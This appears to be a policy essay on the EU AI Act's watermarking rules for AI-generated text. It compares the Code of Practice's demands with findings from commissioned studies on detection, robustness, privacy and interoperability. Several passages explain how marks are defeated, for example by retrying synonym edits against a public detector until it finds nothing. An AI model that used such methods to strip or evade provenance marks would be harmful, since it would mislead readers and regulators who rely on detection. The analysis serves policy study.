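The Commission ordered expert studies while the Code was being prepared. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026) compares watermarks, marks built into a model's parameters, metadata, logs, and software that detects AI text without a mark. The study finds that each requirement can nearly be met, but that no method meets them all.

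The main conflict is between making a mark survive edits and making it resist forgery. Suppose someone inserts "not" into a 400-token answer about whether two drugs are safe to combine. If the detector's random numbers for each token depend on the two tokens before it, the extra word affects the evidence from only about three tokens. The detector still attributes the text to the AI company, although its meaning is reversed. A digital signature would expose the change, but it would also fail after a harmless correction, and anyone can delete signed metadata.

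Puccetti's study treats quality as an additional property that the Act doesn't require. On a five-step scale, Puccetti gives watermarks the second-best grade, "mild impact", meaning the output changes but readers can't perceive the change. Metadata, logs and detection software get the best grade because they don't change the output. The grade for watermarks covers both green lists and distortion-free schemes, so it understates the effect of a strong green list and overstates the effect of a distortion-free scheme on average quality.

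Puccetti suggests that providers report how much a watermark changes the average likelihood a language model assigns to their text. This would reveal a loss of fluency, but it could easily miss factual errors, because perplexity, which is calculated from the same likelihoods, did not track the flawed medical reasoning that Rieff and colleagues found.

The study recommends metadata for sensitive documents such as medical reports, because its signatures are hard to forge. This would also protect quality, because metadata doesn't change the text and so can't introduce errors such as "pentaprazole" for pantoprazole. But the final Code generally requires a watermark as well as signed metadata for a medical report in a PDF, so the provider still has to choose a watermarking scheme that is safe for text that must be exact.

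*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) also concludes that no existing approach satisfies all four of the Act's requirements. Unlike Puccetti, Souverain includes the language model's quality among the things to measure when applying them. This seems the better reading for designing a test, because a provider can often improve one of the four scores by making the answers worse. Souverain recommends more research on watermarks within the model's architecture.

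For pictures, which have more room for a mark, most of the conflicts don't involve quality. A companion study for the European Commission (2026) identifies tradeoffs among effectiveness, interoperability, privacy, accessibility and cost.

### What each demand would cost

The table lists six requirements that a law could impose on ordinary text, what the Code says about each, and what each requirement mainly competes with.

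| Demand | Position in the Code | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A watermark is present | Required from 200 tokens | Diversity |
| Short or exact text is detectable | Lower reliability accepted | Accuracy |
| The mark survives editing | Required as far as feasible | Diversity or accuracy |
| Anyone can run the detector | Restrictions allowed for now | Robustness and reliability |
| The mark identifies the user | Not required | Privacy and detectability |
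| Downloadable models carry a mark | Encouraged | Reliability |

The first demand is nearly free, because a provider can meet it with a distortion-free scheme and lose little except some diversity.

#### Survival of editing

Under the Code, marking should withstand ordinary changes to text, including swapped synonyms, inserted or deleted characters, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. Deployed text watermarks fall far short of that standard, as OpenAI's tests with synonyms showed.

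Because of the words "to the extent technically feasible", this is not in itself a breach. If an authority instead required a detection rate of 90% after such edits, providers would have to strengthen the signal, which would reduce diversity or accuracy. A capable editor could still remove the mark, according to the theorem of Zhang and colleagues.

#### Public and shared detection

A public detector doesn't affect the wording, but it helps people remove the mark. When synonyms replace 10% of the words, OpenAI's detector misses about a third of 400-token passages. An editor with free access could keep trying different synonyms until the detector found nothing. At that miss rate, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 87% of the time, although attempts on the same passage aren't fully independent. The Code encourages limits on the number of queries, which would slow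 this down.

Puccetti notes that watermarks with a public checking key are less robust than those with secret keys, and that a user would still have to check for each company's mark separately.

Checking a text with several companies' detectors raises the chance of a false positive, just as testing many keys does. If a teacher runs an essay through ten detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, the chance that at least one wrongly flags it is nearly 10%. Keeping the combined rate at 1% would require each detector to have a rate of about 0.1%, so each would miss more marked texts.

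The Code offers companies four ways to make their detectors work together. They can adopt a common access method that sends each query to the right detectors, run a shared detection service, embed a "signpost" (a publicly readable mark that shows which detector to use), or propose something comparable. A signpost would avoid the ten separate tests, but in theory it uses as much of the text's entropy as making a detector ten times stricter. Naming one of ten companies takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and so does the stricter test. A signpost is also easier to alter because anyone can read it.

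Images have more entropy than text in which to embed a mark, so a publicly readable watermark suits them better. Freshfields notes that the second draft of the Code would have required one in images, audio and video. The final version makes it one of four options.

Puccetti proposes a central website that would first look for signed metadata and, if it found none, send the text to each company's detector. The companies would keep their keys, and the text would need no extra pattern. But the website would have the same problem with false positives as the teacher unless it also adjusted the detectors' thresholds.

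#### Identifying the user

The Code encourages providers to record the company, the AI system and the time in a file's metadata, and allows them to add the model's version. It doesn't call for recording the user's identity. Metadata doesn't reduce quality because it is stored outside the content. In free-form text, the same information would compete with detection for the same word choices, as the limits on payloads showed.

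The stronger objection is about privacy, because a mark that names a user could expose a whistleblower or a journalist's source. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, complained that the second draft of the Code did not address privacy in its rules for signed metadata, and argued that general data protection law was not enough. The final Code tells providers to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the richer metadata it encourages. If such information is strictly necessary or a user asks for it, the Code recommends storing it separately from the AI label.

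#### Models that anyone can download

The Code encourages model developers to build in watermarking, but the legal duty falls on the companies that offer finished AI systems. Freshfields says the drafters softened the rules for models, while WITNESS had asked for stronger ones.

Marks in a model's weights would be harder to remove than watermarking software, and MarkTune's marks reduced quality only slightly in tests. But Puccetti judges such marks less effective, less robust and less reliable than ordinary watermarks. Strictly requiring them would therefore lead to many weak marks or push developers to strengthen them in ways that reduce quality. It would also do little about unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

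### The case for a legal requirement

If only one company marks its text, it may lose customers to companies that don't, as the 2023 survey of ChatGPT users suggested. Many Claude users cancelled their subscriptions after Anthropic announced its watermark, according to Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*. A law that binds every provider removes much of this disadvantage, but not all of it, since an American who objects to Claude's watermark can still switch to ChatGPT and get unmarked text.

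A common rule also gives companies a reason to cooperate on detection. Puccetti concludes that no method can be interoperable unless providers reach an agreement with each other and with the authorities. If readers have to guess which company's detector to try, even good watermarks are of little use to them.

If most people who copy AI text leave it unedited, even a mark that determined cheats can easily remove will help researchers measure how much of the web comes from AI.

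### The case against

In *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep*, Lisinska and Castro (2024) argued that watermarks might not be feasible or effective for some kinds of media. Major products now use text watermarks, so the doubt about feasibility is now weaker. The doubt about effectiveness still applies to short, exact or edited text.

A mark also reveals little about what the AI did. CEPA's *AI's Rubberstamp* argues that a mark can't distinguish writing from editing or a grammar check, which matters to the many people who work in English as an additional language. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) lists proofreading and translation among the uses that can leave Claude's mark on human work. The Scholarly Kitchen's *We Can Now Track AI Generated Content* (2026) predicts that people will make uninformed snap judgments about authors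 whose text carries a mark.

The risk is small for light corrections, which rarely leave enough evidence for detection. But if someone writes an article in Polish and Claude translates it, the whole English version carries the watermark even though every idea came from the author.

The exemption for assistive editing may not solve this, because, as Puccetti points out, the Act doesn't define assistive use. Puccetti looks for guidance in the policies of scientific conferences, which generally accept help with grammar, but finds no numerical test for how much help is too much. Anthropic applies its watermark to all text from supported models, so even users who need only standard editing get watermarked text.

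Restricting detectors to experts reduces the risk of false accusations, but it also weakens the main argument for marking text. The Code describes marking as a way to let people distinguish AI output from other content. An ordinary reader who can't use the detector has to rely on a journalist or researcher to check.

Some critics go further and say that the requirement itself makes AI writing worse. Uuk reports that a Commission spokesperson and Dino Pedreschi, another of the Code's chairs, rejected this. They are right about the current rules, at least for average quality, because a provider can comply by using a distortion-free watermark and doesn't have to strengthen it for difficult texts.

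The benchmarks that the Code expects authorities to recognise could change that. If they measured only detection, they would reward distortion where text is most predictable. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a green list needed little text for detection at low temperature. A regulator who saw only that result might conclude that much better detection was technically feasible and expect every provider to match it. A benchmark would have to score the same answers for both detection and correctness to reveal the loss of accuracy that Ye and colleagues measured.
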